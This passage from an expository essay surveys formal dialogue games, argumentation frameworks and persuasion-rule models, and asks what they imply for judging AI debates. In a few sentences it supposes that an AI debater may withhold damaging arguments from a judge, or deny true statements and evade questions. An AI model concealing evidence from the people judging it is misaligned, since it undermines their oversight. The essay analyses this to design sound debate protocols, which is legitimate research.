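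The optional rule is redundant in the intuitionistic game because players can answer each challenge only once, which already prevents stalling. The classical game drops that restriction so that Proponent can give his second answer, and the optional rule stops Opponent from using the same freedom to stall. Clerbout's ranks instead prevent stalling by making Opponent fix a finite number of answers in advance, though she may still return to old challenges.

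### Can a player combine two claims?

Someone who can defend A and can also defend "if A, then B" should be able to defend B. Logicians call this inference modus ponens. Alama and Uckelman use the term "composition problem" for checking whether it holds under a given set of dialogue rules. If it fails, a player may be able to win each step of an argument separately and still lose on its conclusion.

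Perhaps surprisingly, whenever Proponent has winning strategies in N for A and for "if A, then B", he also has one for B. The proof relies on the fact that he can win an "if" statement in N only when the "if" part is atomic or a negation, or when he could already win the "then" part on its own. He cannot win an atomic thesis, because he would have to state it before Opponent did, and Alama and Uckelman deal with negations separately. Yet he has no winning strategy when the inference is itself the thesis, as in "if $p$, then if $p$ implies $q$, then $q$".

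Modus ponens holds for the usual classical and intuitionistic games by Felscher's theorems, because both logics satisfy it. Alama wants proofs that work directly with the players' strategies, partly because a new set of rules may not correspond to any known logic. He only sketches such a proof for the classical game, and the sketch leaves the hardest case open.

In one step of that work, Alama argues that if Proponent can win a formula in the classical game, he can also win it by attacking first and delaying his defences as long as possible. This holds only if he stops attacking once further attacks would bring nothing new. Felscher's classical rules let Proponent repeat attacks indefinitely, so if he always attacked when he could, he might never make the defence that wins.

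Alama also tried to capture logics between intuitionistic and classical logic. One of them accepts "not $p$ or not not $p$", a weaker form of excluded middle. To make Proponent win this formula, Alama let him state $p$ once Opponent had stated either $p$ or "not $p$". This worked, but it also let Proponent win "if not $p$, then $p$". Opponent challenges by stating "not $p$", Proponent replies with $p$, and Opponent has no answer.

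A similar change seems to succeed. If Proponent may state $p$ once Opponent has stated $p$ or "not not $p$", every formula he can win belongs to stable logic, an established system. Alama conjectures but has not proved that Proponent can win every formula of stable logic under this rule. Both changes were sensibly motivated, and Alama had no general theory to predict which one would go wrong.

### A game in which stalling is useless

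Stalling helps Opponent in N because an endless play is not a win for Proponent. *The Strategic Balance of Games in Logic* (Väänänen, 2023) describes the model existence game, where only the player who loses endless plays can stall, and lists dialogical games among its forms. Eloise maintains that a formula could be true in some situation, and Abelard doubts it. They keep a growing set of statements Eloise has committed to. Abelard can pick an "and" statement from the set and add either half, or pick an "or" statement and make Eloise choose which half to add. He wins if the set comes to contain both an atomic statement and its negation, and she wins if this never happens.

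If Abelard repeats a demand, Eloise can repeat her answer and leave the set unchanged, much as repetition did with the set judge's list. Endless repetition only helps her. The order of his demands is also flexible. Väänänen has him follow a schedule that eventually raises every possible demand. Under this schedule, if Eloise never contradicts herself, her answers describe a situation in which the formula is true.

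This game gives the classical result for excluded middle without a special rule on repetition. To show that "$p$ or not $p$" cannot be false, Abelard makes Eloise defend its opposite, "not $p$ and $p$". He asks for each half in turn, and she contradicts herself. He uses the same statement twice, as Proponent used the same challenge twice, but here statements can be reused because they stay in the set.

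### Giles's game: free order, costly repetition

In the 1970s Robin Giles combined Lorenzen-style rules with betting. His game characterises Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth between 0 and 1. Two players, Alice and Bob, break down compound statements until only atomic ones remain, and then test each with an experiment whose result can vary from trial to trial. Whoever asserted a statement that fails its test pays the other player one euro. The risk of an atomic statement $p$, written $r(p)$, is its probability of failing. Alice wins if her expected net loss is zero or less.

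When Alice asserts "if A, then B", Bob can either assert A, which obliges her to assert B, or let the statement pass. In both cases the original statement disappears. The speaker chooses between the halves of an "or" statement, and the other player chooses between the halves of an "and" statement.

The logicians Christian Fermüller and George Metcalfe showed that the order in which the players take up compound statements does not affect who can win. To see why, extend risk to compound statements:

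$$r(A \to B) = \max(0,\; r(B) - r(A)),$$

$$r(A \lor B) = \min(r(A), r(B)), \qquad r(A \land B) = \max(r(A), r(B)).$$

Alice's expected loss under best play is then the total risk of her statements minus the total risk of Bob's. Suppose the players next take up her statement "if A, then B". If Bob challenges it, she takes on B and he takes on A, which adds $r(B)-r(A)$ to her expected loss. If he lets the statement pass, her expected loss gains nothing from it. He chooses the option that adds more, and the amount added equals the risk already assigned to the statement. If the statement is Bob's, Alice chooses the option that gives her the smaller expected loss. The "or" and "and" rules work the same way.

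Each step therefore leaves the total unchanged, whichever statement comes next. Alice's expected loss would be the same whether the players followed a fixed order, drew lots, or let one of them decide.

This works because losses add up and the players deal with each statement once. The players can see every statement, and the order of play and the other statements don't affect a test. If the experimenter grew careless after many tests, the order in which atomic statements were tested could matter, and a player might gain by influencing it.

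Repeating a statement, by contrast, can cost a player money, because each copy is another bet. If $r(p)=0.1$ and each player asserts $p$ once, the risks cancel. If Alice asserts it twice and Bob once, she expects to lose 10 cents. Adding an irrelevant statement also increases her expected loss, unless that statement is certain to pass its test, in which case her expected loss stays the same.

Excluded middle fails in Giles's game. In Łukasiewicz logic, "not $p$" means "if $p$, then a statement that always fails", which has risk $1-r(p)$. When Alice asserts "$p$ or not $p$", her expected loss is the smaller of $r(p)$ and $1-r(p)$, which is 50 cents if the test of $p$ is a coin toss. She cannot try the other half later, because the statement is removed once she chooses one.

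### Treating order as dependence

Computer scientists who study proofs and programs as games deal with order in another way, by recording which moves depend on which and leaving independent moves unordered. In Paul-André Melliès's asynchronous games, two plays are equivalent if swaps of neighbouring independent moves turn one into the other.

*Presentation of a Game Semantics for First-Order Propositional Logic* (Mimram, 2008) applies a related idea to statements about all or some objects. The formula fixes some dependencies between moves, and a particular proof may add more. For example, suppose the claim is that if some invoice is forged, then some ledger entry is wrong. Opponent supplies the forged invoice and Proponent supplies the wrong entry. The two moves can come in either order if Proponent would name the same entry for any invoice, but Proponent has to wait for Opponent's move if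 the entry is the one that records that invoice.

This is close to Thompson's interchange, but Thompson's condition depends on what the rules let the second player know, while Mimram's depends on what information a particular strategy uses. Proponent may know which invoice Opponent picked and still have a reply that doesn't depend on it. Mimram's system covers only a small part of logic, without connectives such as "and" and "or", but Mimram expects the method to extend further.

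### How far the comparison with AI debate goes

In Lorenzen's games, anyone can check mechanically whether a move is legal and who has won, so no judge has to decide which player was more convincing. Both players see the whole record. The effects of repetition come entirely from the rules about who may move, so they would remain in an AI debate even if the judge had perfect memory. The games provide no evidence about whether a real judge would tire of repetition or be swayed by it.

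Repeats are also easier to identify in a formal game, where ranks count challenges to a particular statement, because a language model can make an old point in new words. Even formal rules may treat "$p$ and $p$" differently from $p$, as N does. Repetition rules also matter when players dispute over a graph of arguments, using whole arguments instead of formulas.

Lorenzen's games test whether a thesis holds whatever the facts are, while most AI debates are about particular facts. Critics such as Jaakko Hintikka object that formal dialogues lack the content of real ones. Proponent succeeds by copying atomic statements that the rules force Opponent to make. An honest AI debater cannot count on such statements, because its opponent may deny a true statement or evade the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some newer versions in which Opponent can ask what grounds Proponent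 has for an atomic statement. Väänänen's evaluation game instead checks atomic statements against a given, complete description of a situation. One player always has a winning strategy in that game, but only because the description supplies the facts that an ill-informed judge would lack.

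## Disputes over a graph of arguments: what a new argument can overturn

In an ordinary dispute, people exchange whole arguments rather than taking a single formula apart as Lorenzen's players do. An argument that has lost can recover when a new one defeats its attacker. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, modelled this mathematically by ignoring the arguments' content and recording only which ones attack which. A judge who works out the winner from the finished record of attacks automatically passes the repetition and reordering tests, but one new argument can still reverse the verdict, and the next can reverse it again.

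### Accepting and rejecting arguments

An argumentation framework, in Dung's sense, is a set of arguments plus a list of which arguments attack which. It forms a graph, with a point for each argument and an arrow from each attacker to its target.

Suppose Alice argues that the accounts are in order because an auditor signed them (A). Bob objects that the auditor never saw the south ledger (B). Alice replies that, according to the visitors' log, he opened it in March (C). Bob answers that the clerk filled in the log months later from memory (D). Each argument after A attacks the one before it.

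| Arguments on record | Arguments the judge accepts | Verdict on A |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Accept |
| A, B | B | Reject |
| A, B, C | A, C | Accept |
| A, B, C, D | B, D | Reject |

The judge first accepts every argument that has no attacker, then rejects whatever those arguments attack, then accepts any argument whose attackers have all fallen, and so on until nothing changes. To put this formally, a set $S$ defends an argument if $S$ attacks everything that attacks it. Let $F(S)$ be the set of all arguments that $S$ defends. The judge starts with the empty set and applies $F$ repeatedly. With all four arguments on record,

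$$F(\emptyset)=\{D\},\qquad F(\{D\})=\{B,D\},\qquad F(\{B,D\})=\{B,D\}.$$

The process stops at the smallest set for which $F(S)=S$, which Dung calls the grounded extension. In a chain like this one, A is in the grounded extension exactly when the number of arguments is odd.

Dung offers the theory as an account of the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. In his example, two speakers argue over which of their warring governments is blocking peace talks. The first complains that the other's government does not recognise his, and the second makes the same complaint in return, so the two arguments attack each other. The first speaker then says that the other government is a terrorist one, which justifies his own side's refusal to recognise it and so defeats the counter-complaint. He has the last word because nobody has answered this argument, and he would have it even if he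 had made the argument at the start. The last-word judge in the ledger example, by contrast, looked only at who spoke last.

The grounded extension leaves some conflicts unresolved. Richard Nixon was a Republican, which suggests that he was not a pacifist, and a Quaker, which suggests that he was. These two arguments attack each other, so the grounded extension is empty. A more generous judge can look for admissible sets, in which no argument attacks another and the set defends all its members. An admissible set is a preferred extension if it is not contained in a larger admissible set. The Nixon example has two preferred extensions, one for each argument. A credulous judge accepts an argument that belongs to at least one preferred extension, while a sceptical judge requires it to belong to all of them.

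### What the judge can ignore

Like the set judge, a judge who follows any of these rules ignores order and repetition, because the verdict depends only on which arguments are on record and which attack which. Even if Alice rewords an old argument and the judge records it as a new one, the verdict on every other argument stays the same, as long as the judge gives the copy the same attackers and targets as the original.

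Only some added arguments can change the verdict on A. Praise for the bookkeeper cannot, because it attacks nothing. Under the grounded rule, a new argument can harm A only if some route along the arrows from it to A has an odd number of arrows, and can help A only if some route has an even number. D is three arrows from A and could harm it; C is two arrows away and could help it. The effect does not depend on who makes the argument, so Alice could defeat her own case by pointing out that the log is unreliable.

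This stability requires the judge to settle each attack by content alone. When two arguments contradict each other, many versions of the theory let the stronger one win. Modgil, in *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, describes strength as depending on factors such as a source's reliability or, in law, which statute is more recent. None of these depends on when someone spoke. But if the judge treats the later of two conflicting arguments as the stronger, swapping them reverses the arrow between them, and the mistake carries into everything the judge then calculates from the graph. The same happens if an argument seems stronger because it was made three times.

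### Who may repeat an argument

Two players can dispute a single argument without calculating a whole extension. *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation* (Prakken, 2001) describes such a game for the grounded extension. Proponent states the argument, and the players then take turns attacking each other's latest argument. Proponent's replies must attack Opponent's argument without being attacked by it, whereas Opponent's replies only have to attack. As in Lorenzen's games, a player with no legal move loses. If each argument has only finitely many attackers, Proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the disputed argument belongs to the grounded extension.

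Proponent may not repeat himself in this game, but Opponent may. The ban on Proponent prevents endless disputes but does not affect which arguments he can defend, since Opponent could answer a repeated argument just as she answered it before.

Banning repeats by Opponent instead of Proponent would change the results. Suppose the bookkeeper accuses the clerk of lying, the clerk accuses the auditor, the auditor accuses the director, and the director accuses the bookkeeper. Proponent defends the bookkeeper's testimony. Opponent cites the director against the bookkeeper, Proponent cites the auditor against the director, and Opponent cites the clerk against the auditor. Proponent's only reply is to cite the bookkeeper again, which the grounded rules forbid, so Proponent loses. This is the correct result because every witness has an accuser, so the grounded extension is empty. If only Proponent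 could repeat testimony, Proponent would cite the bookkeeper again and win because Opponent would have no reply.

A credulous judge wants that second result. The bookkeeper and the auditor do not accuse each other, and together they answer both of their accusers, so they form an admissible set. *Credulous and Sceptical Argument Games for Preferred Semantics* (Vreeswijk and Prakken, 2000) presents a game for this kind of judge, with the following rules on repetition.

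| Repetition | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proponent repeats himself | Legal | He may be defending a consistent set that loops back on itself |
| Opponent repeats herself | Illegal within one line of dispute | Proponent has already answered her |
| Proponent repeats Opponent | Illegal | He would be relying on an argument that conflicts with his own |
| Opponent repeats Proponent | Legal, and wins at once | She has turned his own argument against him |

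The last rule matters when the circle has an odd number of members. If the director drops out and the auditor accuses the bookkeeper instead, Proponent defends the bookkeeper, Opponent cites the auditor, and Proponent cites the clerk. Opponent then cites the bookkeeper against the clerk and wins. Without that move, Proponent would win by relying on both the bookkeeper and the clerk, even though the bookkeeper calls the clerk a liar.

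Opponent also needs to be allowed to return to earlier points. Suppose Alice says that the accounts are in order, and Bob can object either that the ledger omits a June sale or that it shows a June payment with no sale behind it. Alice can answer the first objection by saying that the customer cancelled the sale, and the second by saying that the sale went through, and each answer is enough on its own. If Bob can pursue only one objection, Alice gives the matching answer, repeats it when he contradicts it, and wins. If he can go back and raise the other objection in the same dispute, she has to contradict herself.

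Vreeswijk and Prakken's game for a sceptical judge works only on graphs in which every preferred extension is stable, meaning that it attacks every argument outside itself.

### When careless play costs only time

Dunne and Bench-Capon (2001), in *Two Party Immediate Response Disputes*, analyse a credulous game in which, unlike in most games, a player with a winning strategy cannot lose by making a mistake. When Opponent runs out of attacks in one line, she can back up to the most recent point where she has a fresh one. When Proponent is stuck, he can retract everything except his original argument and start again, as long as he does not rebuild a set of arguments that has already failed. Dunne and Bench-Capon prove that, for any finite graph and any argument in it, every finished dispute about that argument has the same winner, whatever moves the players chose.

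For example, suppose x has two attackers, y and z. Both u and v attack y, only w attacks z, and v conflicts with w. If Proponent answers y with u and z with w, he wins in four moves. If he answers y with v, he has no reply to z and has to start again, but he still wins after eight moves.

If Proponent's argument is defensible, the shortest successful defence takes exactly two moves for each supporting argument in the smallest admissible set that contains that argument. The shortest dispute proving that an argument is indefensible can be exponentially long in the number of arguments.

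Dunne and Bench-Capon prove the exponential result by turning logical formulas into graphs. Each formula is a list of clauses, such as "$p$ or not $q$", that must all hold. One argument, $\varphi$, represents the claim that some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Each clause attacks $\varphi$, and $p$ and "not $p$" each attack the clauses they would make true. Those two also attack each other, so Proponent cannot use both. If no choice works, a successful rebuttal of $\varphi$ amounts to a proof of that fact in a system without the cut rule, which lets a proof establish a lemma once and reuse it. Logicians already knew that some formulas have short proofs with cut but only exponentially long ones without it, and the corresponding disputes are exponentially long too.

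A round limit would therefore undo the guarantee, because Bob could be right that Alice's argument has no defence but run out of rounds before he can show it.

### When new information arrives in mid-dispute

The games so far assume that both players can use every argument from the start. In real disputes, one side's answer often gives the other a new argument. Suppose both sides know that the south ledger stayed open until 10 March. Alice says that the accounts are in order because the auditor signed them. Bob objects that the auditor was abroad all month, and Alice replies that he signed by courier on 3 March. Bob can now argue that the auditor signed before the ledger was complete. But this attacks Alice's opening argument, which Bob has already answered, so he can't use it if the rules allow only one reply to each argument.

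Prakken calls a protocol sound if Proponent wins only when the information on record supports his argument. He calls it fair if, once the information supports that argument, Proponent can win any continuation that adds no new information. The one-reply rule is unsound, as Bob's case shows. Letting players return to earlier points in the current line of dispute is not enough either, because the new argument may belong in a line they have left.

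Prakken's remedy is to let players reply to any earlier move, provided that the reply is relevant. A move stands unless some reply to it stands, and a new move is relevant if it changes whether the opening argument currently stands. This rule makes filler and pointless repeats illegal, since they change nothing. Prakken proves that the protocol is sound and fair. However, players can jump between topics, which may make the dispute harder to follow.

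This test of relevance considers only the structure of replies, so somebody still has to judge whether an argument really attacks its target. In *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, Prakken (2005) gives the example that a claim that someone owes $50,000 because the earth is round could pass the test.

The 2005 paper also lets players ask for reasons, concede points and withdraw claims. Proponent is then ahead exactly when the premises that have survived questioning support a justified argument for his claim. This result assumes that the dialogue is finite, that neither player has conceded or withdrawn anything, and that the players have made every counterargument the statements on record allow. The last condition, which Modgil calls playing "logically perfectly", is demanding. He hopes such dialogues could help people and AI systems reason together about ethical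 questions.

Prakken's graph records a repeated argument as a new point, so under that condition a counterargument has to appear as a reply to every copy of its target. If Alice makes the same bad argument in two places, Bob has to rebut it in both.

Questions can also act as padding. An unanswered "why?" counts as a successful attack even though it contains no argument. Prakken notes that a player can keep challenging the premises of each new argument, so most dialogues will end because the participants agree or decide to stop. If whoever is ahead when the dialogue stops wins, a question asked just before the end can decide the result.

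Under a rule against self-contradiction, a debater can lose because of an argument she has abandoned. Suppose Alice's case requires that the auditor saw the south ledger and that his signature is genuine. She first says that he saw the ledger because the clerk was there to open it. When Bob asks how she knows, she turns to a photograph of the auditor signing with both ledgers open. Bob then argues that the clerk, who witnesses all signatures, was on leave, so the signature must be forged. Alice's best reply is that even with the clerk away, the photograph shows the auditor signing. But she has already said that the clerk was there, so the rule forbids her to grant that the clerk was away. The relevance rule also prevents her from withdrawing that statement, because doing so would not change who is ahead. She therefore loses, although she would have won if she had never mentioned the clerk.

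### What a judge can safely leave out of the notes

A judge might want to simplify the record during the debate. After Alice's reply about the visitors' log, the record is that C attacks B and B attacks A. Since C defeats B, the judge deletes B's attack on A. The judge accepts A and C with or without this deletion. Then Bob adds D, which defeats C and so reinstates B. The judge now rejects A on the full record but accepts it on the simplified one, where nothing attacks A.

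Oikarinen and Woltran worked out when such a simplification is safe, in *Characterizing Strong Equivalence for Argumentation Frameworks* (2010). Two graphs $G_1$ and $G_2$ are strongly equivalent under a rule $\sigma$ for selecting extensions if

$$\sigma(G_1\cup H)=\sigma(G_2\cup H)\quad\text{for every graph } H.$$

Here $H$ stands for anything the debaters might add later. No one can check every possible $H$, but Oikarinen and Woltran found a direct test. For each rule they define a kernel, which is the graph without certain attacks that can never affect the result. Two graphs are strongly equivalent exactly when their kernels are identical. Gaggl and Woltran (2011) extended the method to other rules in *Strong Equivalence for Argumentation Semantics based on Conflict-free Sets*, where they call graphs with the same kernel "immune" to new information.

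The kernel removes few attacks. For preferred extensions, it drops an attack only if the attacker also attacks itself and the target either attacks it back or attacks itself too. A witness who testifies that all his own testimony is false attacks himself in this way, so no admissible set can contain him. If he accuses someone who accuses him in return, the judge can ignore his accusation. The grounded rule drops a different set of attacks, but these also all involve self-attacking arguments.

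If no argument attacks itself, two graphs are strongly equivalent only if they are the same graph. A judge who expects further arguments but does not know which ones therefore cannot safely discard even a defeated argument until both debaters have finished. Baumann, Rapberger and Ulbricht (2023) explain that the ability to replace part of a framework without changing later results is especially valuable when knowledge keeps changing, but the theorem allows little such replacement in debates.

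### A judge who is unsure of the graph

A judge may not know whether an argument has any basis, or whether it defeats the argument it attacks. An incomplete argumentation framework marks such arguments and attacks as uncertain. Each way of keeping or removing the uncertain ones gives an ordinary graph, called a completion. The judge can then check whether argument A survives in every completion or only in some.

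Suppose the judge is sure about A, B and C but cannot tell whether the clerk filled in the log later, so D is uncertain. A survives only if D is absent. A cautious judge rejects A because it does not survive in every completion of the graph, while a lenient judge accepts it because it survives in one.

Adding an uncertain argument keeps all the old completions, as the cases in which the new argument is absent, and adds new ones in which it is present. An argument that failed the cautious standard therefore still fails it, and one that met the lenient standard still meets it. Bob can make a cautious judge lose confidence in A by raising a doubt that Alice cannot definitely answer, but neither debater can make that judge confident in an argument by adding uncertain ones.

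Each independent uncertain argument doubles the number of completions, so 20 of them produce more than a million. Under the grounded rule, a computer can evaluate any single completion efficiently, but deciding whether A survives in at least one is NP-complete. Nobody knows an efficient method for solving such problems, although a proposed solution is easy to check. Deciding whether A survives in all completions is coNP-complete, which means that a counterexample is easy to check.

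A small change to Dunne and Bench-Capon's graphs shows why. In the changed graph, each variable $p$ is an uncertain argument that attacks "not $p$", and "not $p$" no longer attacks $p$. A completion that contains $p$ makes $p$ true, and one without it makes "not $p$" true. The argument $\varphi$ then survives in some completion exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the standard NP-complete problem. For the question about all completions, an added argument that only $\varphi$ attacks survives in every completion exactly when no assignment satisfies every clause.

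For a credulous judge who uses preferred extensions, finding one favourable completion is still NP-complete. Checking that every completion has a suitable admissible set is probably harder, because each completion may need a different set. This problem is $\Pi_2^p$-complete, one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

### Debaters who withhold arguments

Uncertainty can also come from the debaters, who may withhold damaging arguments. In 2008 Iyad Rahwan and Kate Larson asked when debaters would have no reason to withhold them. In their model, each participant privately holds some arguments and chooses which to reveal. Participants want the judge to accept as many of their own arguments as possible, and the judge accepts the grounded extension of the revealed graph.

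Rahwan and Larson proved that if none of a participant's arguments attacks another of their own, either directly or through a chain with an odd number of attacks, then revealing all of them is a best choice whatever the other participants do. Economists call a procedure with this property strategy-proof. The result holds because revealing one argument can defeat another only if a chain with an odd number of attacks connects them.

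AI debaters will often not meet this condition. If Alice knows that the clerk filled in the visitors' log from memory, she holds both A and D, which is three attacks away from A. She does better if she keeps quiet and hopes that Bob doesn't know.

If Bob does know the argument, Alice gains nothing by withholding it. Suppose that the full graph is finite, that both debaters know all of it, and that the judge applies the grounded rule to whatever they reveal. If A belongs to the grounded extension of the full graph, Proponent has a winning strategy in the grounded game, and Alice can state every argument that the strategy uses. The record then already contains an answer to anything Bob adds. If A does not belong to the grounded extension, Opponent has a winning strategy, and Bob can likewise state every argument that it uses.

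Each debater therefore needs only enough turns to state a fixed set of arguments. Once both have that many, the order of turns, permission to repeat and further turns do not affect who can win. With fewer turns, a debater may have to leave out an argument that the case depends on, as Bob did when he had to open a ledger first and had only one turn.

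## A listener who can hear only a few arguments

A debater with too few turns to make every argument has to leave some out, and a listener who knows this can learn from which ones the debater chose. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, worked out the best rules for a listener who hears only two arguments. Under these rules, the debaters speak in turn, and the same reply can succeed against one argument but fail against another, even though all the arguments are equally informative.

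### Five facts and two arguments

Suppose a company has five branches, and Alice and Bob are debating whether most of them made a profit last year. Alice says they did, and Bob says they didn't. Both know the result at every branch. The listener knows none of the results and thinks profit and loss equally likely at each branch, which gives 32 equally likely combinations. The listener wants to side with Alice if at least three branches made a profit, and with Bob otherwise.

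To make an argument, a debater produces one branch's accounts, which nobody can forge. Each debater may cite only branches that help their own side, so Alice cites profits and Bob cites losses. A listener who had time for three arguments could always decide correctly by asking Alice for three profitable branches, so Glazer and Rubinstein allow only two arguments in total.

Before the debate, the listener announces a persuasion rule, which determines the winner for every possible pair of arguments. The debaters know the rule and play as well as they can. The best rule is the one that lets the wrong side win in the fewest of the 32 combinations. A combination in which the wrong side wins half the time counts as half a mistake.

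Counting arguments is almost useless here. If each debater makes one argument, the count is tied at one each unless every branch made a profit or every branch made a loss. A listener who breaks these ties with a coin toss makes 15 mistakes on average, many more than a listener who uses the best rules.

| Who speaks | Fewest mistakes in 32 combinations |
|---|---|
| Alice alone, with two arguments | 4 |
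| Both at once, with one argument each | 5 |
| Alice and then Bob, with one argument each | 3 |

When Alice speaks alone and any two profitable branches are enough for her to win, she wrongly wins in all ten cases where exactly two branches are profitable. The listener can do better by putting branches 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 4 and 5 in another, and requiring both of Alice's branches to come from the same group. Any three profitable branches include two from the same group, so Alice still wins whenever she should. She wrongly wins only when the profitable branches are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5.

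Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, show why the listener must make at least four mistakes when there is a single speaker. Suppose exactly three branches made a profit. Alice can win only by citing two of them, and she could cite the same two if the third had made a loss. So for every trio of branches, the listener errs either when exactly those three are profitable or when only two of them, and no other branches, are. There are ten trios, and each pair of branches belongs to only three of them, so three mistakes can account for at most nine trios.

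When both debaters speak at once, one of the best rules arranges the five branches in a circle and lets Bob win only if he cites a branch next to the one Alice cites. If only branches 1 and 2 made a profit, Bob can beat branch 1 with branch 5 and branch 2 with branch 3, but he has to guess which one Alice will cite, so each side wins half the time. The same happens in nine other combinations, and being wrong half the time in ten combinations counts as five mistakes in all.

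### The best rule for speaking in turn

Letting Bob hear Alice's argument first removes the guesswork. Glazer and Rubinstein give the following rule, which leads to only three mistakes.

| Alice cites | Bob wins only if he cites | Alice is sure to win if these made a profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 | 2, 4 and 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 1, 4 and 5 |

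If Alice cites branch 2, she proves that it made a profit and in effect claims that branches 3 and 5 did too. Bob can refute that claim by showing a loss at either one. The listener therefore learns about three branches from at most two sets of accounts.

Alice wrongly wins when the only profitable branches are 1 and 2, or 3 and 4. She wrongly loses when the profitable branches are 1, 3 and 5, because Bob can answer branch 1 with branch 2, and branch 3 or 5 with branch 4.

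No rule for speaking in turn can bring the listener below three mistakes. Alice has five possible opening arguments, so a rule gives her at most five winning combinations like those in the last column. A combination of two branches causes one mistake, because she also wins when only those two are profitable, but it covers three of the ten trios that should win for her. A combination of three branches causes no mistakes but covers only one trio. Two pairs and three trios cover at most nine of the ten, so the listener makes at least one mistake in addition to the two caused by the pairs. Using fewer pairs leaves at least three trios uncovered, and using more pairs causes at least three mistakes. If a single branch were enough to win, that alone would cause five.

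### What a reply gives away

Suppose Alice cites branch 1 and Bob answers with branch 3. Alice wins, even though each has proved one fact. Bob would have cited branch 2 if it had made a loss, so the listener can infer that it made a profit. Four combinations of results are still possible, and Alice deserves to win in three of them.

Now suppose the results at these two branches are reversed, so that Alice cites branch 3 and Bob answers with branch 1. Alice wins again, this time because Bob didn't cite branch 4. Neither branch is a good answer to the other. Blanchenay (2010) notes in *Sequential versus simultaneous debates* that branches 4 and 5 show the opposite pattern, since each defeats the other when it comes second. The winner depends on which branch comes first in four of the ten possible pairs.

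Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every rule with only three mistakes violates a principle one might expect a sensible listener to follow, which is to settle every pair of arguments the same way regardless of order. Their later note, *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, calls this the debate consistency principle: of any two arguments, exactly one is a persuasive reply to the other. Counting pairs and trios as before shows that a listener who follows the principle makes at least five mistakes. One way to make exactly five is to arrange the branches in a circle and let each lose to the next two, so that Alice needs three profitable branches in a row.

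### The same verdicts with a different speaking order

The best rule's table of verdicts depends only on who cited which branch, so the listener could apply it without knowing who spoke first. The order still matters to the debaters, and changing it while keeping the same table changes the number of mistakes.

| Speaking order | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Alice first | 3 |
| Neither hears the other | 5 |
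| Bob first | 7 |

For example, suppose only branches 1 and 3 made a profit, so Bob should win. If Alice goes first, Bob answers branch 1 with branch 2, or branch 3 with branch 4. If Bob goes first, he has no argument that beats both of hers, so she cites whichever one he hasn't countered.

A designer could make the order irrelevant by hiding each debater's argument from the other, which is the situation covered by Thompson's interchange of moves. The best rule then leads to five mistakes instead of three. If Alice speaks alone, the listener can ignore the order of her two arguments and make only four mistakes, so in this model ignoring order altogether need only add one mistake in 32 combinations.

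This drawback exists because the listener draws conclusions from what the debaters leave out. In one of Kovařík and Carey's models, where the judge updates only on the facts the debaters reveal, speaking order does not affect the outcome.

### New kinds of move, and repeated arguments

The listener can avoid all mistakes without hearing more evidence if Alice may make claims without proving them. In the procedure Glazer and Rubinstein suggest, Alice names three branches, and Bob wins if he shows a loss at any of them. This requires only one set of accounts, but it works only if Bob speaks second. If he had to show his loss first, Alice could name three of the other four branches and win every debate.

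Letting Alice concede a point also removes every mistake, even though each debater still makes only one argument. Under the best rule without concessions, she wrongly loses when branches 1, 3 and 5 made a profit. With concessions, she can show that branch 4 made a loss, and Bob must then show a loss at branch 1, 3 or 5, which he can't do. Glazer and Rubinstein construct the rule so that, whichever three branches made a profit, Alice has a concession or an ordinary argument that Bob cannot answer.

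In this model, the result of the addition test therefore depends on what is added. Either a third argument from Alice or a wider choice of moves within the same two turns would eliminate the listener's mistakes. Irrelevant remarks would do harm if they took up one of those turns.

Repetition does harm if the listener doesn't notice it. Under the rule for a single speaker, Alice needs two profitable branches from the same group. If she could cite the same branch twice and have it count as two, one profitable branch would always be enough. She would then wrongly win in all 15 combinations that have one or two profitable branches, instead of only four of them.

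### How people choose a reply

Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that people already judge a reply by the argument it answers. They asked 38 students at Tel Aviv University to imagine debating whether education had improved in most of the world's capitals. The opponent has shown that it got worse in Bangkok, and the student has time to cite an improvement in only one of Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City. Half the students chose Manila, and no more than 21% chose any other city. In a second group of 62, the opponent cited Amsterdam instead, and 78% chose Brussels.

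The students may have assumed that nearby cities have similar schools. Such an assumption was less likely in another question, which asked about expert reports on which of two television channels was better on each weekday. To counter a report about Tuesday, 69% of 58 students preferred a report about Wednesday to one about Thursday. The later note adds a question in which a friend praises the musician on the far left of a band. About 66% of students thought it more persuasive to criticise the musician standing next to him than the one fourth from the left.

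Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that a distant reply sounds like an admission that the speaker had no closer one. These small surveys asked students what they would say or find persuasive, and did not test whether listeners reached better decisions. In *Effective Persuasion*, Chen and Olszewski derive a different pattern from a model of how debaters value the audience's beliefs. Under their assumptions, the first speaker should begin with weaker arguments, and the second should answer weak arguments with weak ones and strong with strong.

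Speaking in turn may lose its advantage when the rule has to be one that people can state in words. Suppose the listener can describe the five cities only as "Far East" (Bangkok and Manila) or "not Far East". The best rule for speaking in turn then requires the second debater to answer a city with another from the same group, and it leads to seven mistakes. With the same groups, a rule that requires a single speaker to cite two cities from one group leads to only four. The results for speaking in turn change with other vocabularies. If the five items stand in a line and the second debater has to cite a neighbour of the first debater's item, the listener makes five mistakes. If the listener can only ask for an item that ranks higher in some order, the minimum is ten.

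With more facts, the listener has many more possible rules to choose from. *Natural Rules for Optimal Debates*, by Chevaleyre and Maudet, studies a single speaker with 21 facts. When they divided the facts into seven groups of three and asked the speaker to prove all three facts in one group, the listener was wrong in 21% of cases. A randomly generated list of about 100,000 acceptable combinations of nine facts reduced this to 8%, but nobody could state such a rule in ordinary language. They left two-speaker debates for later work.

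### Measuring how much each side has to choose from

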